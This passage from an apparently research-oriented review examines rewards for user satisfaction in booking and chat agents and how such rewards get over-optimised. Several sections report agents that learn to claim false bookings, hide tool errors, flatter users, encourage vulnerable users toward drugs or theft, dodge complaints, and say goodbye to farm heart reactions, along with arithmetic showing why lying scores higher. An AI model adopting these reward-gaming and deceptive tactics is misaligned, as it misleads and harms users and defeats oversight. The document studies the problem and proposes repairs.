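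The quality reward probably helps more on the harder task because success is rare at first. An agent rewarded only for success learns little from a series of failures, whereas a quality rating can still distinguish a near miss from a hopeless conversation. If so, the success reward might have caught up with more training than the 1,000 dialogues Rojas-Barahona used. She also averaged only three runs and tested without the noise that had caused trouble for Ultes and colleagues. The gain depended on the subject too. In the restaurant test, success with the quality reward was 55 percentage points lower than with the success reward, with a spread of about 26 points between runs.

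### Emotion throughout the agent

Feng and colleagues compared two booking agents in 2024. SimpleLoop trained on the standard reward. EmoLoop trained on their emotion reward. It also received the user's recognised emotion as an input and chose a tone for each reply (neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative).

They built a second pair of agents, SimpleLLAMA and EmoLLAMA, from a large language model. EmoLLAMA could recognise emotions and choose a tone, but both agents learned only by imitation, without a reward. In the table, simulated sentiment is the average over all turns, with positive turns scored as +1, neutral turns as 0 and negative turns as −1.

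| Agent | Simulated success | Simulated sentiment | Success reported by people | Sentiment reported by people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLoop | 55.6% | 0.337 | 79.8% | 3.85 |
| EmoLoop | 53.1% | 0.405 | 91.7% | 4.15 |
| SimpleLLAMA | 33.0% | 0.214 | 81.9% | 3.97 |
| EmoLLAMA | 34.2% | 0.250 | 89.4% | 4.16 |

EmoLoop made simulated users happier, but its success rate with them fell slightly, a change that was not statistically significant. With people, its success rate rose by 11.9 percentage points. Part of this contrast may be due to how the two trials measured success. The simulator compared the outcome with the user's goal, while people reported whether they had found everything they needed. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may be more likely to say yes.

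EmoLLAMA had no emotion reward, yet its reported success was 7.5 percentage points higher than SimpleLLAMA's. This suggests that the emotion reward was not the main reason for the improvement with people, and that recognising emotions and choosing a tone may account for much of EmoLoop's gain too. Feng and colleagues attribute EmoLoop's larger gain to reinforcement learning, although EmoLoop and its baseline also differ from the LLAMA pair in basic design.

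In simulation, Feng and colleagues tested some of EmoLoop's components separately. Adding the emotion input and the emotion reward to SimpleLoop raised sentiment from 0.337 to 0.354. Adding only the choice of tone raised it to 0.361. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the full system's increase to 0.405 was. A reward for the user's mood is perhaps more useful to an agent that can choose its tone. But the researchers did not test the reward without the emotion input, so the reward's separate effect is unknown.

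Training on the standard reward also improves users' moods. Before reinforcement learning, average sentiment was 0.244 for SimpleLoop and 0.273 for EmoLoop. SimpleLoop gained 0.093 from the standard reward, while EmoLoop gained 0.132 from the standard and emotion rewards together. Simulated users seem happier when an agent does its job better, which may explain about 70% of EmoLoop's gain. Some of the rest could come from a larger per-turn penalty, since EmoLoop lost 3 points for a neutral turn and SimpleLoop lost 1.

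### Sentiment and success rewards compared

LUSTER provides the clearest evidence about the reward, because its developers trained the same agent on each reward separately. They started with a language model that had learned to book hotels, trains and so on by imitation. They then taught it to recognise emotions and choose a tone, again by imitation. Finally, they trained this version further with the sentiment reward, the success reward or both. (The success reward includes the usual cost of 1 point per turn.)

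*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* gives results for two language models, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. The *concept error rate* measures how often a reply leaves out a detail the agent had decided to include or invents one it had not.

| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: concept errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment | Phi: concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
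| Imitation only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| With emotion and tone | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| With emotion, tone and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| With emotion, tone and success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| With emotion, tone and both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

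Training Llama with the sentiment reward alone made users much happier, but it lowered success by 5.4 percentage points compared with training by imitation alone, and it increased concept errors. The developers suggest that the agent could please the simulated user even when its replies contained invented or incomplete information.

With Phi, the same reward raised success by 2.6 percentage points. The developers suspect that different language models exploit the reward in different ways and that training on sentiment alone is unstable. A reward that worked with one model may therefore not work with another.

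Using both rewards produced the highest success rate with each model, but adding the sentiment reward to the success reward increased success by only 1.1 percentage points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi. The developers tested each version on 3,000 dialogues, and at that sample size two equally good agents would typically differ by about 1 percentage point by chance. Differences between training runs would add to this variation.

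The gain in sentiment was not reliable either. When the sentiment reward was added to the success reward, average sentiment rose by 0.013 with Llama and fell by 0.008 with Phi. Most of the improvement seen with the sentiment reward alone disappeared once the agent was also rewarded for completing tasks.

The same paper tested EmoLoop and SimpleLoop again under harder conditions, in which the simulated user had to work out each agent's meaning from its words. EmoLoop succeeded in 37.2% of dialogues and SimpleLoop in 35.2%, the reverse of their order in 2024. The difference was small both times, so the emotion reward probably has little effect on success in simulation. The developers also tried instructing a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, to consider the user's emotions. This barely changed its success rate (32.3% to 32.0%) or sentiment (0.229 to 0.230). They point out that this agent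 gave long, exhaustive answers in short conversations, which left it few chances to adapt.

People rated three of the agents after talking to them. Reported success was 82.6% for EmoLoop, 87.8% for the imitation-only version of LUSTER and 90.9% for the full version. Average sentiment was 3.86, 4.05 and 4.22 out of 5, respectively. Each agent received fewer than 100 ratings, so the difference of 3.1 percentage points in success between the two versions of LUSTER could easily be due to chance. Comparing such ratings across trials is also risky, since EmoLoop had scored 91.7% in the 2024 trial.

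Two language models also compared dialogues from the two versions of LUSTER, and both preferred the full version. However, they were instructed to consider the agent's "emotional performance", which may have favoured the agent trained to show emotion.

### How the rewards changed behaviour

The table compares the three reward designs on five aspects of behaviour that success rates and average sentiment don't show. None of these experiments used a success reward without a per-turn cost, so that column gives the incentive such a reward would create, not a measured result. The last column combines experiments that added user feedback to the standard reward with those that used feedback instead of the success reward.

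| Behaviour | Success reward only | With per-turn cost | With user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No reason to be brief, unless later rewards are discounted | Every extra turn costs the same | Shorter dialogues in most simulations |
| Repetition | No direct penalty | Same cost as any other turn | Fewer repeated prompts in the trial with real callers |
| Clarification | Worth asking if it helps at all | Worth asking if it helps enough to cover the cost of a turn | More questions from LUSTER, possibly because of its success reward |
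| Tone | Matters only if it affects success | Matters only if it affects success or length | More enthusiastic and appreciative replies from EmoLoop |
| Success | The only aim | Weighed against length | Between 55 percentage points lower and 16 higher |

The evidence on clarification comes from people's conversations with the two versions of LUSTER. Rules and a language model identified each behaviour, and experts checked the results.

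| Behaviour | Imitation only | Full LUSTER |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks a clarifying question | 53.1% | 72.7% |
| User seems satisfied | 54.1% | 69.7% |
| Agent ends on a warm note | 10.2% | 22.2% |
| Agent apologises or repairs a mistake | 18.9% | 22.0% |

The increase in clarification is probably too large to be due to chance, but the small increase in apologies could be. The developers also looked for signs of frustration, the behaviour most relevant to a dissatisfaction penalty, but their table has no figure for it.

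The rise in clarification is reassuring, because a penalty for annoying people might be expected to make an agent ask fewer questions. But the full version of LUSTER differs from the imitation-only one in its emotion training and in both rewards, and the success reward alone may have caused the increase. An agent that scores 120 points more for succeeding than for failing has a strong incentive to ask for missing details.

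Some of the extra questions were pointless. After one person had received all the information she wanted and said thanks, LUSTER asked what day she would like to travel, where from and where to. The simulator may be part of the cause, since its predecessor, EmoUS, simulated little annoyance at unnecessary questions.

LUSTER could also recover from a mistake. In another conversation, a user needed a train, and LUSTER asked them for a postcode and a phone number. When the user objected, it apologised for the confusion, named a specific train and offered to book it.

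After reinforcement learning, EmoLoop chose an enthusiastic or appreciative tone more often than it had after imitation learning, and an apologetic or compassionate one less often. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a strategy for getting positive reactions from the simulated user. It may suit a routine booking, but a user with a genuine complaint may want an apology.

EmoLoop also apologised when it had no reason to. A user wrote that he was excited about his trip to Cambridge and asked about a gallery. EmoLoop began its answer with "I'm sorry", and when he asked why, it apologised for the confusion. The emotion reward may not be the cause, because the imitation-only version of LUSTER, which had no reward and no emotion training, did something similar. When a user asked why it was apologising, it replied that it was a bot and "programmed to apologize" even without any reason.

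A direct reward for positive language can make an agent sound kinder while making the conversation worse. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, found this with casual chat agents, which had no task to complete. They collected about 45,000 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots and used them to train new agents on various rewards. A penalty kept each agent's language close to that of an ordinary language model. One of the new agents greeted a user by wishing them a great day and all the best. When the user thanked it, it replied that it was so excited to meet new people.

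Eighty people rated these agents on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table shows four of the agents. The total is the sum of the five ratings, and the last column shows how positively people responded during the chat, on a standardised scale where higher is better.

| Agent | Quality | Diversity | Total | Positive responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reward | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
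| Rewarded for its own positive sentiment | 1.90 | 1.88 | 12.05 | 0.14 |
| Rewarded for the user's positive sentiment | 2.60 | 2.90 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for avoiding repetition | 2.48 | 2.95 | 15.48 | 0.05 |

Among the eight agents that Jaques and colleagues trained on one reward each, the one rewarded for its own positive sentiment drew the most positive responses but received the lowest quality and overall ratings. People evidently respond kindly to kind words even when they think little of the conversation. The agent's low diversity score suggests that people rated it poorly because it kept saying similar things.

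Rewarding the user's sentiment did less harm. The resulting agent's total was lower than the original model's, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. None of the eight rewards produced a higher total than the original model's. The agent rewarded for avoiding repetition came closest.

Jaques and colleagues note that some services may want positive, polite language even if some users then like the conversation less. For a booking agent, the harm could be more serious than dull conversation, since the sentiment reward alone also led LUSTER to leave out or invent more details.

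## When the penalty asks for the wrong behaviour

Suppose the detector never makes a mistake, so the agent loses points at every turn where the user is displeased and at no others. Reducing the number of these turns can still be the wrong aim. A reward is *misspecified* if, even with perfect measurement, it ranks behaviours differently from how the designer would. A dissatisfaction penalty is misspecified whenever the agent could upset fewer people by serving them worse. That can happen when the agent isn't to blame for the upset, when the annoyance is worth causing, when unhappy users leave, or when some people sound angrier than others.

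### Upset that the agent did not cause

A user asks for a room on Friday at the hotel where she got married. The agent replies that it is full and suggests another hotel around the corner. "Oh no, I was so looking forward to that," she writes. She sounds unhappy for three turns and then books a room at the second hotel. The agent has done nothing wrong, but Shi and Yu's reward subtracts 5 points instead of 1 for each unhappy turn. The booking therefore earns 12 points less than it would have if the first hotel had been free.

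If every possible reply would upset the user equally, the penalty lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. But if a worse reply would upset her less, the penalty can favour it. For example, the agent could say that it is still checking, or book the other hotel without mentioning that her first choice was full. LUSTER's comparison of six replies doesn't prevent this, because an evasive reply that avoids the disappointment would score higher than five honest ones that cause it.

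Some agents already respond badly to requests they can't meet. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) tested five language models with simulated users who ask for unavailable services, such as a window seat when the booking software has no option for seats. One of the models, Qwen3-235b, succeeded in 77.8% of booking tasks with cooperative users but only 62.4% with these users. It also invented far more results that the booking software never returned. Penalising such an agent for disappointing users would further encourage it to make things up.

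The same simulator can simulate an impatient user, who may become angry when the agent admits that it can't do something. Each such admission makes anger more likely, and once angry, the user stays cynical for the rest of the dialogue. With Feng and colleagues' weight of b = 2, a dissatisfied turn scores 2 points lower than a neutral one. A single honest admission that leaves the user angry for eight turns would therefore lower the total reward by 16 points.

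Feng and colleagues' reward already includes a fix, since it scores only the emotions that the agent caused. The disappointed hotel guest belongs under "fearful", the only EmoWOZ label for a negative reaction to an event, so her turns receive the same penalty as neutral ones.

One drawback of this repair is that comforting the user raises the agent's reward only if she becomes satisfied with the agent, not if she just becomes neutral.

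A harder problem is that the labels record whom the user seems to blame, and users can blame the wrong party. If the agent searches for Saturday by mistake and reports that the hotel is full, the user is disappointed by an event rather than by the agent, so the agent isn't penalised for its own error. Users also blame the agent for problems it didn't cause. Zhou and colleagues give "why can't you just waive the fees" as an example of how real customers push back, and the cause there may well be company policy. An agent could even learn to avoid penalties by shifting the blame, for example by saying "the hotel's system is down".

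A more reliable test is whether a better agent could have avoided the problem. If the agent says a hotel is full, the designer can repeat the search with the user's correct details and waive the penalty only if there was no room. This is easy in simulation, where the program has the user's goal, but much harder with real users. The test also doesn't work cleanly when the agent gives unavoidable bad news rudely, since both the news and the rudeness contribute to the user's reaction.

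### Annoyance worth causing

A caller wants to move his booking to another night. The agent asks for the reference number and then for the postcode on the account. "I've already given you my name, what more do you want?" he says. He gives the postcode, and the agent changes the date. Skipping the postcode question would have saved a turn and kept him in a better mood.

At b = 2, a confirmation question that annoys the user loses the agent 5 points, but it can recover them by raising the chance of success. An identity check does nothing for an honest caller. It protects another customer, whose booking an impostor might try to change. The success reward also discourages the check, because it depends on whether the caller got what he wanted, even if he is an impostor. If one caller in 500 is an impostor, the check can lose the agent 5 points with each of the other 499. When the check stops the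 impostor, the agent loses another 120 points, because the reward counts the call as a failure. An agent that maximises this reward should therefore drop the check.

In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) use the term *positive friction* for steps that deliberately slow a conversation down to get a better long-term result, even if the user finds them unwelcome. They instructed a booking agent to state its assumptions, ask probing questions and spell out details in full. With simulated users, its success rate rose from 56.4% to 62.8%, while the average dialogue stayed at 4.8 turns. A per-turn penalty would therefore not have discouraged this friction. A dissatisfaction penalty might have, but the experiment didn't check whether the extra questions annoyed anyone.

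Too much friction can also be harmful. In a text-based game about household tasks, probing questions raised the success rate from 51.5% to 59.0%, but using all three kinds of friction lowered it to 46.1%. İnan and colleagues suspect that the talking used up steps the agent needed to finish the task. They also warn that too many questions can frustrate users and make them less willing to continue. Some annoyance is therefore a useful warning, and the designer has to distinguish it from annoyance at a necessary step.

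Refusals raise the same difficulty. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) describes customers who ask for a human when none may be available. Saying no is reasonable, but it can frustrate them. An agent under a dissatisfaction penalty might promise a call back that nobody will make. If staff are available, it might hand over too many customers, since it would then receive no more of their complaints. Shim and colleagues saw excessive handovers with difficult users even without such a penalty. They had to leave out eight test tasks where a handover was the correct answer, because an agent could have passed them by giving up.

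The simplest fix for identity checks is to take the decision away from the agent by having the booking software refuse any changes until the caller has given the postcode. The penalty can stay, because it now affects only how and when the agent asks. The agent might learn to request both details at once and explain why it needs them. Waiving the penalty for that turn would be worse, because the agent would have no incentive to ask politely.

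This repair depends on the designer knowing which steps are necessary. If the designer builds a pointless check into the software, it will keep annoying people, and the agent can't learn to drop it. The compulsory check also lowers the agent's reward for these dialogues, so an agent that can transfer callers or end conversations may do so before it reaches the check.

### Users who leave or give in

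A user asks to change her train ticket, but the agent offers to sell her a new one. She explains again, and the agent repeats the offer. She closes the window without replying, so there is no further turn to penalise. A more docile user might say "OK, thanks" and pay for a second ticket without expressing any displeasure.

Assessments of human staff can also miss customers who give in. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a call-scoring guide. If the customer shows no sign of dissatisfaction or rejection at the end, the assessor must not mark the agent down for it. A customer who gives in therefore counts as having had an acceptable experience.

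These omissions can make a worse agent look better. Suppose two agents each serve 1,000 users. With either agent, 800 users have no trouble and complete a booking in eight turns. The other 200 run into a problem and complain at the third turn. The patient agent keeps trying to help them. Each of them complains at five turns in all, and half have a booking by the eighth turn and the other half fail. The brusque agent answers the first complaint so badly that all 200 leave at the fourth turn without saying anything more.

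The returns below are undiscounted and use Shi and Yu's numbers for success, failure and length. The penalty is 3 points per displeased turn. For the survey, contented users give a rating of 5, annoyed users who stay to the end give 2, and those who leave don't answer.

| | Patient agent | Brusque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings | 900 | 800 |
| Displeased turns | 1,000 of 8,000 (12.5%) | 200 of 7,200 (2.8%) |
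| Average survey rating | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Average return without the dissatisfaction penalty | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Average return with the dissatisfaction penalty | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The brusque agent makes 100 fewer bookings but has a better survey rating and far fewer displeased turns. With the penalty, its return is also slightly higher, even though the reward still includes success. To have the higher return, the patient agent would need to help more than 53% of the 200 users in trouble, compared with 13% without the penalty.

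Call centres have a similar problem with waiting times. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines telephone lines for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Many callers who hang up try again, but a standard queueing model assumes that they never do, so in the model each hang-up shortens the wait for everyone else. Managers who rely on the model will employ too few staff.

The obvious fix is to penalise walk-outs. In the example, 12 points per walk-out would restore the patient agent's original lead, because the brusque agent avoided four displeased turns at 3 points each. But the designer then has to distinguish a walk-out from a temporary pause. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) points out that customers of text-based services may leave a conversation for a while to find information or do something else.

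A penalty for every silence would punish an agent for answering a question completely, because a satisfied user may also have nothing more to say. In *Can You be More Social?*, Wang, Papangelis and colleagues (2020) studied text messages from a ride-sharing company's support staff to new drivers, and found that drivers were less likely to reply within 24 hours to very positive ones. The researchers suspected that many of these messages congratulated drivers on finishing a step and didn't need an answer. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 conversations about a purchase contained no relevant later message from the user, so the records can't show whether the advice helped.

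The last message before a silence often helps show whether the user walked out. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) studied crisis counselling by text message and counted a conversation as abandoned if the counsellor's last message contained a phrase such as "haven't heard from you" or ended with an unanswered question. A booking service could likewise count a silence as a walk-out only if the agent had asked for something and there was no booking yet. This rule would catch some walk-outs but would miss the user who bought the second ticket.

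The designer needs evidence from after the conversation to detect users who gave in. *RehearsalBench* (2026) uses bank call records to estimate how often people who hung up call again and how often an answered call leads to a repeat contact. A designer could penalise a booking agent later, when a user returns with the same problem. The delay would make it harder to work out which action was at fault, and the agent would not be penalised for users who went to a competitor.

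### Users who are rude by habit

In *Are Current Task-oriented Dialogue Systems Able to Satisfy Impolite Users?*, Hu, Lee and Chen (2022) gave six dialogue agents the taxi request "Pick me up from the hotel" and a ruder version, "From the hotel. Where else? Don't waste my time, OK?" None of the six booked the taxi for the rude user. One apologised that it couldn't find anything, and another said "Enjoy your stay. Goodbye."

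The example comes from a collection of 1,573 MultiWOZ dialogues in which eight native English speakers rewrote 10,667 user turns. An automatic classifier had judged 99% of user turns in the original data polite. The writers imagined being, for instance, tired and hungry after a long flight, or asking for help for the third time after getting wrong answers. They had to keep the meaning of each turn. When they checked one another's work, they rated the rewrites on average 4.68 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and 1.96 for politeness.

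All six agents did worse with the rude versions. An overall score that combines task success with similarity to the original replies fell by 7.5% to 15.8%. People also judged two of the agents on 50 polite dialogues and their rude versions. Success fell from 80% to 70% for UBAR and from 78% to 64% for PPTOD. The samples are small, but the results agree with the automatic ones.

The agents seem to have had trouble understanding what the users wanted. PPTOD's performance fell further as the rude turns got longer. It also did worse with sharp, sarcastic users than with the most abusive ones, whose insults often came with a clear request. Hu and colleagues retrained the agents on automatically generated rude dialogues. The two agents that people judged improved slightly, to 72% and 68%, but the automatic success rate fell for all six.

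None of these experiments used a dissatisfaction penalty, but we can work out what one would encourage. The emotion reward treats abuse as dissatisfaction with the agent, although Feng and colleagues note that abusive wording usually has little to do with the context. If a user insults everyone however they treat him, the agent can reduce the penalty only by spending fewer turns with him. The agent therefore needs a higher chance of success to continue with him, or with any dissatisfied user, than with a neutral one. Agents already understand rude users less well, so these users are also less likely to reach that higher threshold.

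The reverse happens to people who hide their irritation. An agent that can recognise them could ask them the same question repeatedly and be penalised only for the extra turns. It would learn to take less care with them than with people who complain.

A possible repair is to measure each user's displeasure against their own usual level. If a blunt user starts at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rises to 0.9 after a mistake, the agent would be penalised only for the increase of 0.2, and not for his bluntness. But if he arrived angry because the same service failed him yesterday, the agent would have less reason to calm him down. And if he is already at the top of the scale, further mistakes would add no penalty. Using his past conversations to set the usual level would help when he arrives angry, but the company would have to keep a record of his displeasure.

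Training with difficult users also helps. Shim and colleagues trained a small language model on dialogues with cooperative users, and it succeeded in 85.1% of tasks with impatient ones. Adding several kinds of difficult user to the training data raised this to 89.6% and slightly improved success with cooperative users. But designers should check what such agents learn to say. All five of the larger models in the same study apologised much more to impatient users. Shim and colleagues think the apologies used up steps the agents needed for the task and may have made users more impatient.

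### The case for satisfaction as the main objective

Despite these problems, Ultes, Miehle and Minker argue in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* for rewarding user satisfaction rather than task success. Task success reflects only the system's view of the conversation, while the user decides whether to use the service again. Measuring satisfaction also doesn't require knowing what the user wanted, which is a great advantage once the agent talks to real users.

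One experiment tested this idea with simulated callers who wanted bus times. One reward gave 20 points for success, and the other gave 20 points if the estimated interaction quality at the end was at least 4 out of 5. Both subtracted 1 point per turn. After 1,000 training dialogues, the agent trained on quality succeeded 56.3% of the time and the one trained on success 45.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Average estimated quality was 2.0 for the agent trained on quality and 1.5 for the other. These results only weakly support the idea, because both agents were still poor, simulated callers can't feel dissatisfied, and the same estimator provided both the quality reward and the final quality scores.

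Stronger evidence comes from the people who played customers in Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench study, who also judged whether the agent had succeeded. They rated 70.6% of the dialogues that failed the automatic test as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They therefore rated about two thirds of the dialogues as successful whether or not the agent had passed. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also nearly the same for both groups.

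Some of this disagreement comes from how the test is scored. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes only if the final database exactly matches a single correct answer and the agent's replies contain certain required text. A different booking that suits the user just as well counts as a failure. The test also gives the same score to a completed task and a correct refusal, though a customer would hardly see them as the same result.

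The participants weren't always right either. They were playing a role and would never take the flights they booked, so they may have missed mistakes that would matter to a real passenger. The survey let them answer "no" because of company policy, so some of the dialogues they called unsuccessful may have been correct refusals. Zhou and colleagues also note that τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and scoring. The results show that the success test misses things people care about, but not that people's judgements can reliably replace it.

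User satisfaction is a good main objective when users can judge the result straight away, are the only people it affects, and can easily say what they think. Choosing a restaurant or improving the wording of a letter meets these conditions fairly well. Task success should come first when a mistake may stay hidden until later, when someone else would bear the harm, or when a rule forbids what the user wants. For example, an agent that changes bank details should check the caller's identity, however much this annoys the caller.

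When an agent books a hotel, the guest is the best judge of whether the suggested hotel suits her, but she may not notice that the agent has booked the wrong Friday. The designer can base the reward for the suggestion on her satisfaction and the reward for the booking on whether it matches the details she confirmed.

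## What happens when the agent optimises the signal too hard

A satisfaction estimator can be fairly accurate when training starts and badly wrong by the end, because the agent learns to give the replies the estimator overrates. This is *over-optimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the outcome it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. The clearest examples come from agents that write their own sentences. One of them learned to tell users it had made their booking when the booking tool had returned an error.

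### How training finds the estimator's mistakes

A reply's score is the user's true satisfaction plus the estimator's error. In ordinary dialogues the errors may be small or roughly cancel out, so the estimator looks reliable. But during training the agent tries many replies and repeats those that score well, whether they are good or merely overrated, because the score doesn't distinguish the two. Early in training, the agent can usually find plenty of real improvements, such as not asking the same question twice. Once it has found them, overrated replies may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

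Suppose a user wants a room on Friday and every hotel in town is full. The agent can tell her so, or it can claim to have booked a room. The table shows how she might rate the service out of 5.

| Agent's reply | Rating when the dialogue ends | Rating on Friday night |
|---|---|---|
| "There are no rooms left." | 2 | 3 |
| "Your room is booked." (false) | 5 | 1 |

If the agent lies to a user about her hotel booking, she is delighted until she arrives at the hotel, long after the agent has received its last reward. The truth would have disappointed her but given her time to make other plans. Ultes and colleagues calculate the reward as −T + 5(iq − 1), where T is the number of turns and iq is the interaction quality score. If both dialogues last six turns, and the truth gets an iq of 2 and the lie a 5, the agent receives −1 for the truth and 14 for the lie.

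The mistake is to treat the user's mood when the dialogue ends as her satisfaction with the service. A better mood detector wouldn't help, because she really is delighted at that moment.

Adding a success reward helps less than one might expect. Both dialogues fail because there is no room to book, so each loses 40 points under Feng and colleagues' reward, and which reply scores higher depends on the user's mood. At b = 2, the honest reply loses 5 points for a dissatisfied turn, while the false reply loses only 1 for a satisfied turn. The honest reply still loses 3 if the designer counts the user's disappointment as a reaction to an event. If the designer relies on users to report success, as is often necessary outside simulation, the false reply counts as a success and gains another 120 points.

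An agent that almost never lies can soon be lying almost every time. Say it claims a false booking in one of every 1,000 replies to requests like this. In each round of training, it writes four replies and learns to imitate the one with the highest score. The lie wins whenever it is among the four, so after one round its share is

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

Over five more rounds, it rises to 1.6%, 6.2%, 23%, 64% and then 98%, assuming that the agent imitates perfectly and nothing holds it close to its original behaviour. Testing the estimator before training would have given almost no warning, because overrating one reply in 1,000 by 4 points adds only 0.004 points to the average error.

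### Ratings before and after the user knows the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in agents that advise shoppers. A simulated customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see which of three products has it. She asks the assistant, decides whether to buy, and rates the conversation. The researchers trained one assistant on ratings the customer gave immediately, and another on ratings she gave after learning more about how her decision had turned out.

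During training, the first assistant's ratings rose while the value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained on later ratings said truthfully that none did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the finished assistants. Each person rated the service twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

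| Assistant trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Value of decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A survey at the end of the conversation would have shown no difference between the two assistants. But immediate ratings correlated significantly with the value of people's decisions only for the assistant that wasn't trained on them, which suggests that such ratings can be informative until an agent trains on them.

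These participants worked to the researchers' requirements and spent none of their own money. All the training ratings came from a language model. Even so, the study is good evidence that real people can leave a conversation content with an assistant that has misled them.

### Three ways to raise the score without better service

An agent can get high satisfaction scores from the estimator when the user is not satisfied, much as Niu and Bansal's politeness classifier gave its highest scores to stock phrases.

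It can also change when or whether the user reacts, for example by ending the dialogue before she has a chance to complain.

The agent can also change what the user feels or believes, by flattering her, talking her out of what she wanted, or telling her something false. The false booking changes what she believes, which delays her reaction.

A more accurate estimator of user dissatisfaction only prevents the agent from exploiting its errors. If the user leaves before complaining, or is happy because she believes a lie, the dialogue contains no displeasure for any estimator to detect.

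### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta's chatbot lets users react to a message with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these reactions as a reward. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but those who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

The researchers trained an estimator on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. It worked very well for comparing ordinary chatbots. Across ten versions of the chatbot that the researchers had not directly optimised for hearts, the estimator's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts.

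They then trained three versions of a large language model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The reward for all three also included helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

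| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The estimator correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But the version with the highest weight had also started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

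Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where users often gave a heart as they were leaving. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. In those conversations, the user's decision to leave probably led to both the goodbye and the heart. The estimator learned only that the two went together, so the agent could raise its score by saying goodbye to people who wanted to stay.

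The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Even if each goodbye were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a cheerful tone may be part of what users want.

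It is therefore hard to say how much worse the service became. The helpfulness score comes from another estimator, and Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the new versions were less likely to return. They found that both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Many of those questions were probably offers of more help, but a booking agent that stopped asking questions would make more mistakes.

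An early warning sign appeared at a weight of 0.1, where the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled, although the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes like those at 0.3.

### False bookings learned from user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests a scenario very close to the false-booking example. A simulated user asks an agent to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.

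One copy of a small language model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) was the agent, and another played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Users tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned the error, and the agent learned to stop mentioning it. It did one of three things instead:

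- It said that the booking had gone through.
- It tried to put the user off, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in this weather.
- It carried on asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

The last of these only postpones the bad news, but a postponement is enough if the rating comes first.

Similar problems appeared in three other settings. When users described a temptation such as drugs or theft, the agent learned to encourage them. When users were unsure about trying something risky, it left out the drawbacks. When they asked about politics, it agreed with even the most extreme opinions. The problems also appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to one small model.

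### Why a few vulnerable users are enough

No user in the booking experiment could see the error, so the lie could work on anyone. But many people would give a low rating to an agent that encouraged someone to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the temptation setting in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of all users, the agent learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

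An agent that encouraged everybody would gain points from the 2% but lose them from the other 98%, whereas one that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the 2% and avoid the loss. This targeting is hard to notice because it changes the overall rate of harmful replies by at most 2 percentage points.

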